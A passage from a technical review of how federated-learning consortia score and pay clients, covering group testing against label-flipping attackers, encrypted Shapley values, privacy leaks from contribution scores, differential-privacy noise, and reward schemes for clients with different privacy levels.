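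In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight overlapping groups of four. The server could subtract one group's sum from another's, but every combination mixes at least four clients, so a client is about as well hidden as it would be under secure aggregation with only four participants. The server needs only one test round, which takes roughly twice the traffic of a normal round because the groups have 32 places for 15 clients.

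In a test with photographs, five of the 15 clients labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model misclassified 38% of horses as deer. The better of two group-testing rules reduced this to 5%, close to the 4% that the server could have reached if it had known who the attackers were. But the rule also excluded honest clients, and overall accuracy fell from 78.1% to 76.5%.

False alarms matter more when the clients' data differs. On skin photographs from several imaging systems, the method reduced accuracy, averaged over the classes, from 63.3% to 60.7% when there were no attackers. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that it can flag honest clients whose unusual data makes the shared model worse on the server's validation set. A children's hospital among adult hospitals would run the same risk. Group testing also gives only a list of clients to exclude, not a contribution score.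 *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell Amat and Pejó, 2025) combines group testing with quality inference to get both.

### Scoring on a blockchain

A consortium of competitors may not trust anyone to run the server. Ma and colleagues replace the server with a blockchain, a record that the clients maintain together. One client proposes the scores, the others repeat the calculation, and the result stands only if they agree. This works as long as most clients are honest.

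To keep updates private, one method divides the clients into random groups in each round and uses secure aggregation within each group. It then computes Shapley values for the groups from their average models, and divides each group's value equally among its members. On a small set of handwritten digits from nine clients, this took 2 seconds with two groups and 77 seconds with nine. But with nine groups, each client is alone in its group, so everyone sees its update.

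Sharing credit within groups also moves scores towards the average, though less than Everybody-Else does. In the additive game with eight useful clients and one that adds nothing, random groups of three would pay the useless client $833 on average and the others $1,146 each. The average model of each group is visible to all the other clients, who may be competitors. If a client's model changes little between rounds, regrouping can expose it. From the sums of A and B, of A and C, and of B and C, anyone can work out A:

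$$A = \frac{(A + B) + (A + C) - (B + C)}{2}$$

*BlockFLow* (2020) takes a more open approach in which every client tests every other client's model on its own data. A client's score is the lower of its model's median rating and a measure of how closely its own ratings match the medians. That measure depends on the client's single largest mismatch, so a rating that differs from the median by 0.2 reduces it from 1 to 0.43 before rescaling. This discourages lying, but an honest children's hospital could lose credit for rating models for adults much lower than other clients do.

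### Computing with encrypted models

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) uses it to compute federated Shapley values. Clients send encrypted models and encrypted test data. The server averages the models for each coalition and runs them on the data, and clients decrypt intermediate results for the steps that encryption handles badly.

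A faster version uses two servers and splits each test record into two random-looking shares. For example, 17 could become 62 and 55, which add up to 117, or 17 if the count restarts at 100. Each server holds one share, so neither can read the record. Because the shares are unencrypted, the servers multiply an encrypted model by ordinary numbers, which takes much less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers.

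Zheng and colleagues also skip test cases whose result they can predict. If two models both classify a case correctly, they assume the average of the two models will too. They prove this for linear classifiers, and it was nearly always true for the neural networks in their experiments.

Scoring five clients over ten rounds of training on handwritten digits took about 16 minutes without encryption. With encryption, it took 76 hours with one server, 11 hours with two, and about 3 hours with two servers and skipping. Running tasks in parallel made the first two encrypted versions about ten times as fast. The scores computed with encryption were very close to the unencrypted ones, so this is the only design here that gives nearly exact federated Shapley values while hiding individual updates.

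The number of coalitions is still a problem. Five clients require 31 models per round and twelve require 4,095, so with twelve clients the 11 hours would become about two months, or roughly a week in parallel. The method is also secure only if the two servers do not collude with each other or with any client. All clients share one decryption key, so a single client colluding with a server could decrypt everyone's models.

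## What do contribution scores reveal, and what does added noise do to them?

Encryption can hide the clients' updates, but a client's score can still reveal information about other clients' data because it depends on that data too. In the duplicate-data game, B's Shapley value falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when A joins with the same data. B can test a model trained on its own data and see that it reaches 0.6, so it can infer from a score of 0.3 that another client holds similar data. Since $m$ clients with the same data score $0.6/m$ each, B can also work out how many such clients there are. C scores 0.3 whether or not A joins, so it learns nothing about A from its score.

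Real datasets rarely overlap so neatly, and several partial overlaps could also bring B's score down to 0.3. But B may know that A is the only client to have joined since the last scores came out. If B is a clinic for a rare disease, it has then learned what kind of patients A treats. Payments proportional to scores reveal the same thing, because B's share of the budget falls from 67% to 33%.

### Finding out whether a record is in the data

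Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, used this effect in an attack that infers whether a particular record is in a dataset. The attacker submits a copy of the record and looks at its score, which tends to be lower if the original is already there. To judge what counts as low, the attacker first computes the copy's score in 32 simulated datasets, each with and without the original, and then checks whether the real score fits better with the scores from the datasets that include the original or those that don't.

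Wang and colleagues attacked scores for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the label of a test case from the $K$ most similar training records. Across nine datasets and eight values of $K$, the attack's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.77. AUROC is the chance that the attack rates a random member of the dataset above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only two of the 72 settings exceeded 0.7. The leak is modest, but they were only trying to show that it exists, not to build the best attack. The same attack should be harder in federated learning, where one person's record usually has little effect on a whole hospital's score.

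### How much noise hides a client?

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a score. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set of outputs $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O]$$

Neighbouring datasets differ in one unit, such as one record or one client. Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*, applied the standard method, the Laplace mechanism, to Shapley values. It starts from the sensitivity of the score $f$, which is the largest change that one unit can cause:

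$$\Delta = \max_{D, D'} |f(D) - f(D')|$$

The mechanism then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $\Delta / \varepsilon$. The standard deviation of this noise is $\sqrt{2}\,\Delta/\varepsilon$.

In the duplicate-data game, A's presence changes B's score by 0.3. Hiding this change at $\varepsilon = 1$ requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.42, which is larger than any of the three clients' scores. With this noise, if B initially thinks a duplicate is 50% likely, its score can't make it more than 73% sure either way.

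Publishing all three scores takes more noise. When A joins, B's score falls by 0.3 and A's rises from zero to 0.3, so the scores change by 0.6 in total. The noise's standard deviation therefore has to double to 0.85. At least one of the three noisy scores is negative about two-thirds of the time, which makes it hard to divide a budget in proportion to them.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the sensitivity has to cover any data a client might bring, and 0.3 is the change in just one example.

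### One record or a whole client

Record-level privacy hides whether one patient is in a hospital's data. Client-level privacy hides everything about the hospital's data, including whether it took part.

Hiding a whole hospital can take far more noise than protecting one patient. Suppose one patient's record can change any hospital's score by at most 0.001. With $\varepsilon = 1$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0014 protects that patient and hardly affects a score of 0.3. But it doesn't hide a hospital with 1,000 patients, because the guarantee for all of them together has an $\varepsilon$ of 1,000, which is effectively no protection.

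Client-level privacy also conflicts with scoring itself. Suppose everyone can see client $i$'s score. The guarantee must hold for any two datasets that $i$ might bring, including an excellent one and an empty one. For any threshold $t$, therefore,

$$\Pr[\text{score} < t \mid \text{empty}] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{score} < t \mid \text{excellent}]$$

If the excellent dataset reaches the threshold 95% of the time, it misses it 5% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the empty dataset can then miss it at most 13.6% of the time, so it reaches the threshold at least 86% of the time. The guarantee limits pay too. If the payment is between $0 and $10,000, the expected payments for the two datasets can differ by at most

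$$\$10{,}000 \times \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

This is $4,621 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and about $500 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Scoring is still possible with a larger $\varepsilon$. For 95% of excellent datasets to reach a threshold that 95% of empty ones miss, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 2.9.

The argument changes if only client $i$ sees its score, because nobody needs to hide a client's data from the client itself. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) distinguishes between releasing all the scores to an analyst and giving each owner only its own. In the second case, a score can depend on the owner's data without limit, and only the other owners' data needs protection.

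This doesn't remove the problem in the duplicate-data game. B's Shapley value should halve when A joins, but B isn't supposed to find out that A has joined. A private score for B must therefore either be noisy or depend little on the other clients.

Clients can also pool their scores to work out another client's. Shapley values add up to the group's utility, so if B and C have 0.3 each and measure the shared model's utility at 0.9, they know that A has the remaining 0.3.

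### Why averaging over coalitions doesn't help

Averages are usually easy to protect. If 1,000 people report ages between 0 and 100, one person can change the mean by at most 0.1, and by less in a larger group. The Shapley value is also an average, taken over 512 coalitions for each of ten clients, so one might expect it to be easy to protect too.

Each person's age enters the mean once, whereas client $j$ belongs to half of the coalitions that client $i$ could join, and those coalitions carry exactly half the weight in $i$'s Shapley value. If every marginal contribution is between 0 and $\gamma$, client $j$ can change $i$'s score by up to $\gamma/2$, however many clients there are. A changes B's score by 0.3, which is the limit when $\gamma = 0.6$.

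The Shapley weights keep a score's sensitivity bounded, however many terms a record enters. Fu and colleagues write that the sensitivity grows with the number of terms, which would be true of a plain sum. Adding clients shrinks the scores but not the noise. If ten clients share a utility of 1, their scores average 0.1. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise needed for a single score has a standard deviation of 0.71.

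Fu and colleagues also measured the problem with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They estimated Shapley values for individual records, flipped one label and estimated them again. The table compares the largest change in any score with the average size of a score. The last column gives the noise that change would require, calculated from the Laplace formula.

| How they sampled coalitions | Largest change ÷ average score | Noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ ÷ average score |
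|---|---|---|
| At random | Over 100 | Over 141 |
| Every size equally often | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| One fixed size | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Random joining orders | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Random orders, stopping early | 4.7 | 6.6 |

Some of these changes may not be due to the flipped label. Training and sampling are both random, so two estimates can differ even on identical data, and the least precise sampling method has by far the highest ratio. However, this was only one flipped label, and another change to the data could have had a larger effect.

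### Scores designed for privacy

Watson and colleagues reduce the sensitivity by restricting the learning algorithm to stable methods, such as regularised logistic regression, for which adding one record to $k$ others changes the loss by at most $c/k$, where $c$ is a constant. Adding a record to a large coalition therefore changes the loss little, so their valuation algorithm mostly samples small coalitions. Any particular record then rarely enters the calculation, which further reduces the noise needed.

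With $\varepsilon = 1$, the rank correlation between the private and non-private scores was 0.61 on census data and 0.89 on diabetes data. But the accuracy guarantee is weak, because it only keeps the error below a fixed limit, say 0.1, while under the same assumption (with $c = 1$) no record among a million could score above about 0.000015. The assumption also isn't proven for neural networks, and it would help much less with twelve hospitals, because no coalition has more than twelve members.

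Wang and colleagues instead changed the classifier. In their original nearest-neighbour method with two classes, one extra record can change a score by at least 0.25, while a typical score among $N$ records is around $1/N$. The proof uses a tiny dataset with one useful record. When someone adds a second record that does the same job, the first record's score falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

Their replacement, Threshold KNN-Shapley, uses all the records within a fixed distance of the test case instead of the nearest $K$. A record's score then depends on the other records only through three counts:

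- how many records there are
- how many are within the distance
- how many of those have the correct label.

One record changes each count by at most one, so the server can add noise to the counts and compute the scores from the noisy counts. The noise changes the scores little if hundreds of records are within the distance.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the private scores detected wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.93 on three datasets. Adding noise directly to the original scores lowered the AUROC to about 0.5. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the membership attack fell to roughly chance, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.58. Without noise, the attack on the threshold version reached 0.80, so the protection comes from the noise.

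The server adds noise to the counts once and uses the same noisy counts to score every owner, after removing that owner's own record. Owners who pool their scores therefore learn nothing about anyone else beyond what the noisy counts reveal. If the server used fresh noise for each owner, a large group could average much of it away.

This design suits a marketplace well if each person sells one record to a trusted platform. It suits federated learning less well, because the server has to see the records, and the scores are for a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of the model the clients trained. A hospital with 1,000 records can also change each count by 1,000, so client-level privacy would require 1,000 times as much noise.

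### Where to add the noise

Clients can add noise to their updates before sending them, so they don't have to trust the server. Each client can also choose its own $\varepsilon$, though adding more noise may lower its score. *Data value estimation on private gradients* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that, with added noise, evaluating a client more often can make its score less reliable.

In this setting, every new evaluation requires a new gradient from the client, which reveals a little more about the client's data. For the total $\varepsilon$ to stay the same over $k$ evaluations, the variance of the noise in each gradient has to grow in proportion to $k$. Because the loss is curved, the variance in each measured contribution then grows as $k^2$. Averaging over the $k$ evaluations divides this variance by $k$, so the variance of the average still grows in proportion to $k$.

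In one test with handwritten digits, Banzhaf scores detected wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.985 without noise and 0.53 with noise at $\varepsilon = 1$. Zhou and colleagues raised the latter to 0.83 by having the client send the running average of all its noisy gradients so far and by ignoring the earliest evaluations. Averaging gradients that are already noisy uses no additional privacy budget.

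In a test with 50 federated clients, independent noise lowered the AUROC by 0.20 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, while running averages lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.04. However, a running average includes gradients from older models, so it may lag behind what the client's data would contribute now. Repeated evaluations should be less of a problem for the federated Shapley value, because the server tests many coalitions with the same updates, but clients still send new updates every round.

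Fu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without noise added during training, and ranked records by how well their gradients agreed with those of test images. The two rankings shared only 52% of their top 100 records when $\varepsilon$ was 68, which is very weak privacy, and 47% when it was 4. Since the overlap barely depends on $\varepsilon$, much of the disagreement may come from any disturbance to training. Comparing two noise-free runs with different random seeds would help to settle this. The scores were still fairly good at finding wrong labels.

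Another option is to add noise to the utility of each coalition. In the duplicate-data game, removing A's data lowers $v(A)$ and $v(AC)$ by 0.6 each and leaves $v(AB)$ and $v(ABC)$ unchanged, for a total change of 1.2. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise in each of the seven utilities needs a standard deviation of 1.70. The resulting noise in each Shapley value has a standard deviation of 1.13, compared with 0.85 if the server adds noise directly to the three published scores. With twelve clients, each client belongs to 2,048 coalitions, and the noise would have to hide that client's effect on all of them.

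Watson and colleagues prefer to add noise to the final score for a similar reason. They also point out that training each coalition's model privately is meant to hide the effect of one record, which is what a marginal contribution measures.

| Where the noise goes | Who must see unprotected information | Effect on rankings | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Nobody except the client | Can get worse with more evaluations, though running averages help | Scores can still add up, but the model may be worse and earn less |
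| Utilities | Whoever tests the coalitions | Poor with many coalitions | Shapley values add up to the noisy total, but identical clients get different pay |
| Final scores | Whoever computes the scores | Depends on the gaps between scores | Scores no longer add up, and small ones may become negative |

If two clients score 10 and 1, adding noise of 0.5 to each score almost never changes their order, but it could easily raise or lower the second client's share of a budget by half.

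### What a data union has to disclose

Clients also give up some privacy just to be scored. *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs, 2025) studies a data union, which pools its members' data and bargains with a buyer on their behalf. The buyer may need only a fraction of the records, but it can't tell which ones until it has examined them all. Members whose data proves worthless have then disclosed it without being paid.

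The simulation used Yelp reviews and a model that predicts whether readers will find a review helpful. The union released noisy copies of the reviews, and the buyer averaged successive copies to reduce the noise. Each copy used a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 1$. The buyer needed about ten copies of every review before it could reliably identify the valuable ones with Shapley values, so each member had used a total budget of 10 before the buyer knew whose data it wanted. At that level, the formal guarantee allows an output to be 22,000 times as likely with one version of a review as with another.

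The actual privacy loss may have been even higher. Each review was a list of 1,024 numbers, and the results make more sense if each number had its own privacy budget of 1. If that budget had covered the whole list, the noise in each number would have been about a thousand times the number's range, and averaging ten copies could hardly have made the numbers usable.

Mesana and colleagues conclude that every member should get a minimum payment. A consortium with a $10,000 budget could, for example, divide $2,400 equally among its twelve hospitals and the rest by score. Each hospital would get at least $200 for its work and the privacy it gave up. A minimum payment breaks the null-player condition, and a hospital could join just for the $200, so the consortium would need a way to check that members really take part.

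### Bands, private delivery and fewer releases

A consortium could publish only a band for each client, such as low, medium or high. This hides changes within a band, but not ones that cross a boundary. If medium runs from 0.2 to 0.5, B's band drops from high to medium when A joins, and B can draw the same conclusion as before.

In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) show that even yes-or-no decisions can reveal a lot. They used a private set of images to choose similar ones from 12.8 million public images. One method scored each public image by its similarity to the nearest private one. From the list of chosen images alone, their attack recovered every private image that was the nearest match for any public image. Sorting scores into bands is therefore not a substitute for adding noise, although a server can safely sort scores into bands once it has added noise.

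A second method averaged over all the private images. Wahdany and colleagues report that it revealed almost nothing when the private set was large but was risky when the set was small, which is a concern for a consortium with few members. Yet in their test of added noise, which used 1,000 private images, the attack on the averaged scores initially found all 1,000. The two results probably come from different attacks.

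Without added noise, the attack found 98.4% of the private images with the nearest-match method and 100% with averaging, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. With noise at $\varepsilon = 100$, it found 5.4% and 33.2%, respectively. At $\varepsilon = 10$, it found 1.1% and 1.7%, hardly better than guessing. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 is a weak formal guarantee, so noise may stop known attacks well before it provides strong formal protection.

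Private delivery, which gives each client only its own score, stops competitors from reading a public ranking, but they can still pool their scores or draw conclusions from their own. If the test data belongs to one of the hospitals, a score can also reveal information about that data. Suppose the score is the dot product of a client's update and the gradient on the test data. A client can then learn the first number in that gradient by sending the update (1, 0), and the second by sending (0, 1).

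The simplest way to reduce the noise is to release scores less often, because every release uses up some of the privacy budget. Suppose A can change B's total score by 0.3, spread evenly over 25 rounds. If the server releases only the total, noise of 0.42 is enough for $\varepsilon = 1$. If it releases a score every round and B adds them up, the noise in the total is 2.1. Releasing only the total means clients get no early warning that something is wrong with their data, but they don't need a running score to divide the money at the end.

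A more radical option is to score each client against a public reference dataset instead of the other clients' data. If the reference data contains nothing like B's data, B scores 0.6 whether or not A joins, so B's score reveals nothing about A. Ghorbani and colleagues used a similar idea to value individual records, and proved that for stable learning methods these values change little if the underlying population changes slightly.

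The scores of A, B and C would then be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 1.5 for a model worth 0.9. Dividing a fixed budget in proportion to these scores reintroduces the leak, because B's share falls from 67% to 40% when A joins. Paying a fixed price per point avoids the leak, but the buyer then pays twice for the same data.

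## Should a client that keeps more privacy be paid less?

A client can protect its data by adding noise to what it sends, but the noise makes the data less useful to everyone else. Suppose two hospitals have equally good data and one insists on much stronger privacy. Equal pay would reward that hospital for data the others can barely use, but with lower pay it would lose money for protecting its patients' privacy. There are two theories of how much each hospital should get, and under both, the more private one usually gets less.

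### Privacy inside the utility function

*The Fair Value of Data Under Heterogeneous Privacy Constraints in Federated Learning* (Kang, Pedarsani and Ramchandran, 2023) includes each client's privacy choice in the utility function. Client $i$ chooses a level $\varepsilon_i$, from 0 (it shares nothing) to $\infty$ (it shares without noise). A coalition's utility $v(S)$ is what the server can achieve when the members of $S$ share at their chosen levels and all other clients share nothing. The Shapley conditions then apply to $v$ without any extra rule about privacy.

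Kang and colleagues consider a platform, which is a server that earns money from the data. One version of their theory counts the platform as another member of the group. Under the four Shapley conditions, the platform then gets a share too, and the payments to the clients and the platform together add up to $v(N)$.

No coalition earns anything without the platform, so the platform's share $\phi_p$ and each client's share $\phi_i$ must be

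$$\phi_p = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{S \subseteq N} \binom{n}{|S|}^{-1} v(S)$$

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n}{|S|+1}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The other version requires fairness only among the clients. The platform chooses what fraction $\alpha$ of $v(N)$ to pay them in total. The fraction may depend on the amount of utility, but not on how the clients produced it. Each client then gets $\alpha$ times its ordinary Shapley value.

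A consortium of hospitals that runs its own server could simply set $\alpha = 1$.

With $\alpha$ fixed, a client never loses pay by giving up privacy, as long as this doesn't lower any coalition's utility. The client's choice affects only the coalitions it belongs to, so its marginal contributions can't fall. The condition should hold for a well-designed algorithm, because the server can always add noise itself. But Kang and colleagues point out that two earlier algorithms for clients with different privacy levels don't meet it.

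### One answer from each client

In the simplest example, a platform wants to estimate how common something is, and two clients each know one yes-or-no answer. At the start, every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the platform's best guess has an expected squared error of 1/12. One answer reduces this to 1/18, and two reduce it to 1/24. If value is measured by the reduction in error and scaled so that two answers are worth 1, a single answer is worth 2/3.

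If only one client shares, it and the platform need each other, so they get 1/3 each. If both clients share, the formulas give

$$\phi_p = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(0 + \tfrac{2}{3} + 1\right) = \tfrac{5}{9}, \qquad \phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{2}{9}$$

When fairness is required only among clients, a client gets $2\alpha/3$ if it alone shares data, and each gets $\alpha/2$ if both do. The printed payment matrices must contain a mistake, because they swap the two clients and so pay the one that shares nothing.

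Kang and colleagues also derive the utility when the clients share with differential privacy. It is $2/(3 + 24/\varepsilon^2)$ if one client shares and $1/(1 + 3/\varepsilon^2)$ if both do. The table uses these formulas, and adds a case they don't work out, in which only client 2 asks for noise:

| What the clients share | Utility | Client 1 | Client 2 | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 without noise, client 2 nothing | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
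| Both without noise | 1 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.556 |
| Client 1 without noise, client 2 at $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.700 | 0.320 | 0.023 | 0.357 |
| Both at $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.250 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.108 |

When only client 2 asks for noise, it gets about a fourteenth of what client 1 gets, although their data is equally good. The gap is this wide because the noise has to hide client 2's only record. Client 1 gets more than the 0.222 it would have received if client 2 had shared its data without noise.

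Two clients that both want privacy raise each other's pay. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a client is paid 0.037 if it shares alone and 0.071 if the other joins. The platform adds noise only once, to the combined estimate, so the noise matters less when a second client answers. Without noise, however, the second client lowers the first one's pay from 0.333 to 0.222.

### Ten clients, three ways to share

A second example replaces differential privacy with three options: a client can share nothing, share only through secure aggregation, or send its result directly. The platform wants to estimate a different number for each client, such as how much a customer is likely to spend, so that it can target advertisements. Its utility is

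$$U = \sum_i a_i \log \frac{r^2 + 2s^2}{E_i}$$

where $E_i$ is the expected squared error for client $i$ and $a_i$ is that client's importance. The variance between clients is $s^2$, and the variance within one client's data is $r^2$. Of the ten clients, four share directly, five use secure aggregation and one shares nothing.

When the clients differ greatly ($s^2 = 100$, $r^2 = 1$), direct sharers get more than an equal share and clients using secure aggregation get less. The platform can learn little about one client from another's data, and it can't tell from an average which number belongs to whom. When the clients are much alike ($s^2 = 0.1$, $r^2 = 100$), the amount of data matters most, and clients with many records get more than an equal share. Direct sharers still get more than clients with the same amount of data who use secure aggregation, and the difference is considerable for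 clients with 100 records.

Part of that remaining difference probably arises because the example gives the aggregated clients equal weight, however much data each one has. If one has 100 records and another has 10, and $r^2 = 100$, their estimates have variances of 1 and 10, and the plain average has a variance of 2.75, which is worse than using the larger client's estimate alone. Weighting by the number of records, as federated averaging does, would reduce the variance to 0.91, and it works with secure aggregation. Hospitals that weight their updates this way should therefore lose less pay for hiding them than in this example.

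### What a profit-seeking platform would pay

If the platform can choose $\alpha$, it will try to get the data cheaply. Suppose that sharing costs each of the two clients $c$ in lost privacy, and that each keeps its answer private with probability $p$. A client that shares gets $2\alpha/3$ if the other doesn't and $\alpha/2$ if the other does, so its expected pay is

$$\alpha \left( \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p}{6} \right)$$

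It shares if this is more than $c$. The platform keeps $1 - \alpha$ of the utility, and its best policy falls into three regimes:

| Privacy cost $c$ | Best $\alpha$ | What the clients do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | $2c$ | Both share |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | $6c/(3c + 2)$ | Each shares with probability $2 - 3c$ |
| Above 2/3 | 0 | Neither shares |

If an answer's privacy cost is above 2/3, even one answer is worth less than it costs, so giving up is sensible. In the middle range, the platform could pay both clients enough to share, but the second answer would add only 1/3, less than its privacy cost.

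Kang and colleagues prove that the same three regimes appear with any number of identical clients, if each client that gives up privacy adds less than the one before. The two-client example at $\varepsilon = 1$ doesn't meet this condition, because the first answer adds 0.07 and the second adds 0.18.

Fairness among clients doesn't protect them from the platform, because in every regime their expected pay only just covers their loss of privacy. If $c$ is 0.1, each client gets 0.1 and the platform keeps 0.8. Counting the platform as a member would have given each client 0.222.

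Small differences in attitudes to privacy can also have large effects. If the two clients' privacy costs are both between 1/3 and 2/3 and differ even slightly, the platform pays just enough to attract the client with the lower cost.

None of these payments depends directly on what a client loses by giving up privacy. Two hospitals with the same data and the same $\varepsilon$ get the same pay, even if a leak would hurt one of them far more. In the auction in *Privacy as Commodity* (2026), a client's cost is $\varepsilon$ times the value it places on its privacy, and its payment must cover that cost. This minimum payment compensates the client for its loss but doesn't depend on how useful the data is. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes a compromise that multiplies a base price, proportional to the data's Shapley value, by a function of $\varepsilon$.

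Sim and colleagues object to this type of rule because it starts from the Shapley value of the raw data. Whoever calculates that value must see the unprotected data, and the rule doesn't account for how much the noise actually reduces the client's contribution.

### Paying for surprise

Their own method values the noisy data itself. It rewards parties with better or worse models, using the $\rho$-Shapley rule. Each party chooses its own $\varepsilon_i$ and sends a noisy summary of its data to a mediator. For linear regression with inputs $X$ and outputs $y$, the summary contains $X^\top X$, $X^\top y$ and $y^\top y$, which is everything in the data that affects the fitted model. The noise is Gaussian, with variance

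$$\frac{\lambda \Delta^2}{2 \varepsilon_i}$$

where $\Delta$ is the summary's sensitivity to one record. The constant $\lambda$ belongs to a variant called Rényi differential privacy, so these values of $\varepsilon$ aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. A party sends its summary only once, and the mediator can then value as many coalitions as it likes without using up more privacy.

The mediator starts with a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ over the model's parameters and updates it with the summaries $o_S$ from coalition $S$. The coalition's value is its Bayesian surprise, which measures how far the summaries move the mediator's beliefs:

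$$v(S) = \int p(\theta \mid o_S) \log \frac{p(\theta \mid o_S)}{p(\theta)} \, d\theta$$

Like Sim and colleagues' earlier measure, this requires no test data.

As a small example, let $\theta$ be a single number with prior mean 0 and variance 1. A client reports $\theta$ plus an error with variance $V$, which includes both sampling error and privacy noise. The expected surprise is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1 + 1/V)$. Suppose the sampling error alone has a variance of 0.25. The last column shows what happens if the mediator assumes there is no other error:

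| Total error variance $V$ | Expected surprise | Expected surprise if the mediator ignores the privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (no privacy noise) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 2.00 |

The proof that more noise always lowers the expected surprise has three steps:

1. Averaged over all possible reports, the surprise equals the mutual information between $\theta$ and the report, which is how much the report reduces uncertainty about $\theta$.
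2. Choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ has the same effect as taking the original noisy report and adding further independent noise.
3. Processing a report can't add information about $\theta$, and the extra noise removes some.

The same argument works when the mediator also has other parties' reports, so every coalition that includes the more private party has a lower expected value. The values of the other coalitions don't change, so the party's expected Shapley value falls. The proof doesn't cover the reward itself, because the reward depends on a ratio of Shapley values, and the average of that ratio may not fall when the expected Shapley value does.

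### Noise mistaken for information

The trend in the last column of the table is backwards because a mediator that ignores the privacy noise treats every report as accurate. Large noise produces reports far from 0, which the mediator then counts as highly informative. The client with the strongest privacy would therefore earn the most.

When Sim and colleagues ignored the noise added for privacy, a party's value fell on two of three datasets as the party gave up privacy, and didn't rise consistently on the third. With very strong privacy, the party had the highest value of all and received nearly the best model. Scores that reward unusual updates could have the same problem.

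Even when the mediator accounts for the noise correctly, the guarantee holds only on average. In the small example, a client with $V = 1$ has an expected surprise of 0.35, but its actual surprise has about a 9% chance of exceeding 0.80, the expected value for a client without privacy noise. Each party sends only one summary, so this random variation doesn't average out within a project, and two hospitals with the same data and the same $\varepsilon$ can get different rewards.

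The mediator could remove the effect of luck by paying for the expected surprise instead. But that expectation averages over all the data a party might have had, as well as over the noise, so the payment wouldn't reflect what the party's actual data showed. Averaging over the noise alone would require the exact summaries, which the mediator isn't supposed to see.

### Three parties, one changing its privacy

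Sim and colleagues tested the method with three parties on synthetic data, Californian house prices and diabetes records. The parties had 100, 200 and 400 records in the synthetic data, and 20%, 30% and 50% of the records in each of the other two datasets. Parties 1 and 3 kept $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, while party 2 tried six values from 0.004 to 12.5.

As party 2 gave up privacy, its value, its Shapley value and its reward all rose. It went from the least valuable party to the most valuable, although party 3 always had more data. The other parties' Shapley values fell because they had less to add to a coalition that already included party 2.

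Stronger privacy also made party 2's rewarded model less accurate, but it hurt the model party 2 could train from its own noisy summary much more. By that comparison, joining was worthwhile. But a hospital that doesn't need privacy when it works alone would compare the reward with a model trained on its exact data. The method can't guarantee a reward better than that model, because if the parties choose strong privacy, one party's exact data can be worth more than everyone's noisy data combined.

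Another of their measurements suggests that small datasets lose more value from the same privacy level. They computed the surprise with exact summaries and with noisy ones at $\varepsilon = 1$, using either all the records or only those in the lowest quarter of one feature. The table gives the share of the surprise that the noise removed:

| Data | All records | Lowest quarter only |
|---|---|---|
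| Made-up | 41% | 50% |
| House prices | 37% | 56% |
| Diabetes | 26% | 66% |

This happens because the noise depends on how much one record can change the result, and one record can change it more in a small dataset. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a condition, and the clinic reports that share. With ordinary differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise adds 80% to the variance of the estimate if the clinic has 10 patients, but less than 1% if it has 1,000.

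### Neural networks

Kang and colleagues' formulas work for any utility function, including a neural network's accuracy, but more noise is not guaranteed to lower that accuracy. Sim and colleagues' proof requires a summary of the data that contains everything the model needs, and neural networks generally have no such summary. They treated 60% of the house-price data as public, trained a network on it, and applied their method only to the network's last layer.

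Ordinary federated training gives every client the same model, however noisy the client's updates are, which is another problem for the reward scheme.

No later work seems to have extended either theory's guarantees to neural networks trained in the usual federated way. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) repeats the principle that stronger privacy should mean lower rewards, again for Bayesian models. Other recent methods train neural networks but reward or select clients by simpler rules.

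In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025), clients earn tokens according to the privacy level they choose in each round and need them to get the updated model. The scheme outperformed its baseline on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But if tokens depend only on the privacy level, a client with useless data can earn as many as one with excellent data.

*Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) considers privacy levels when selecting clients, and improves accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 10%. *JSAM* (2026) chooses the clients and their privacy compensation together. Being selected less often could hurt a private client more than lower pay would, because a hospital that rarely takes part has little influence on how well the model works for its patients.

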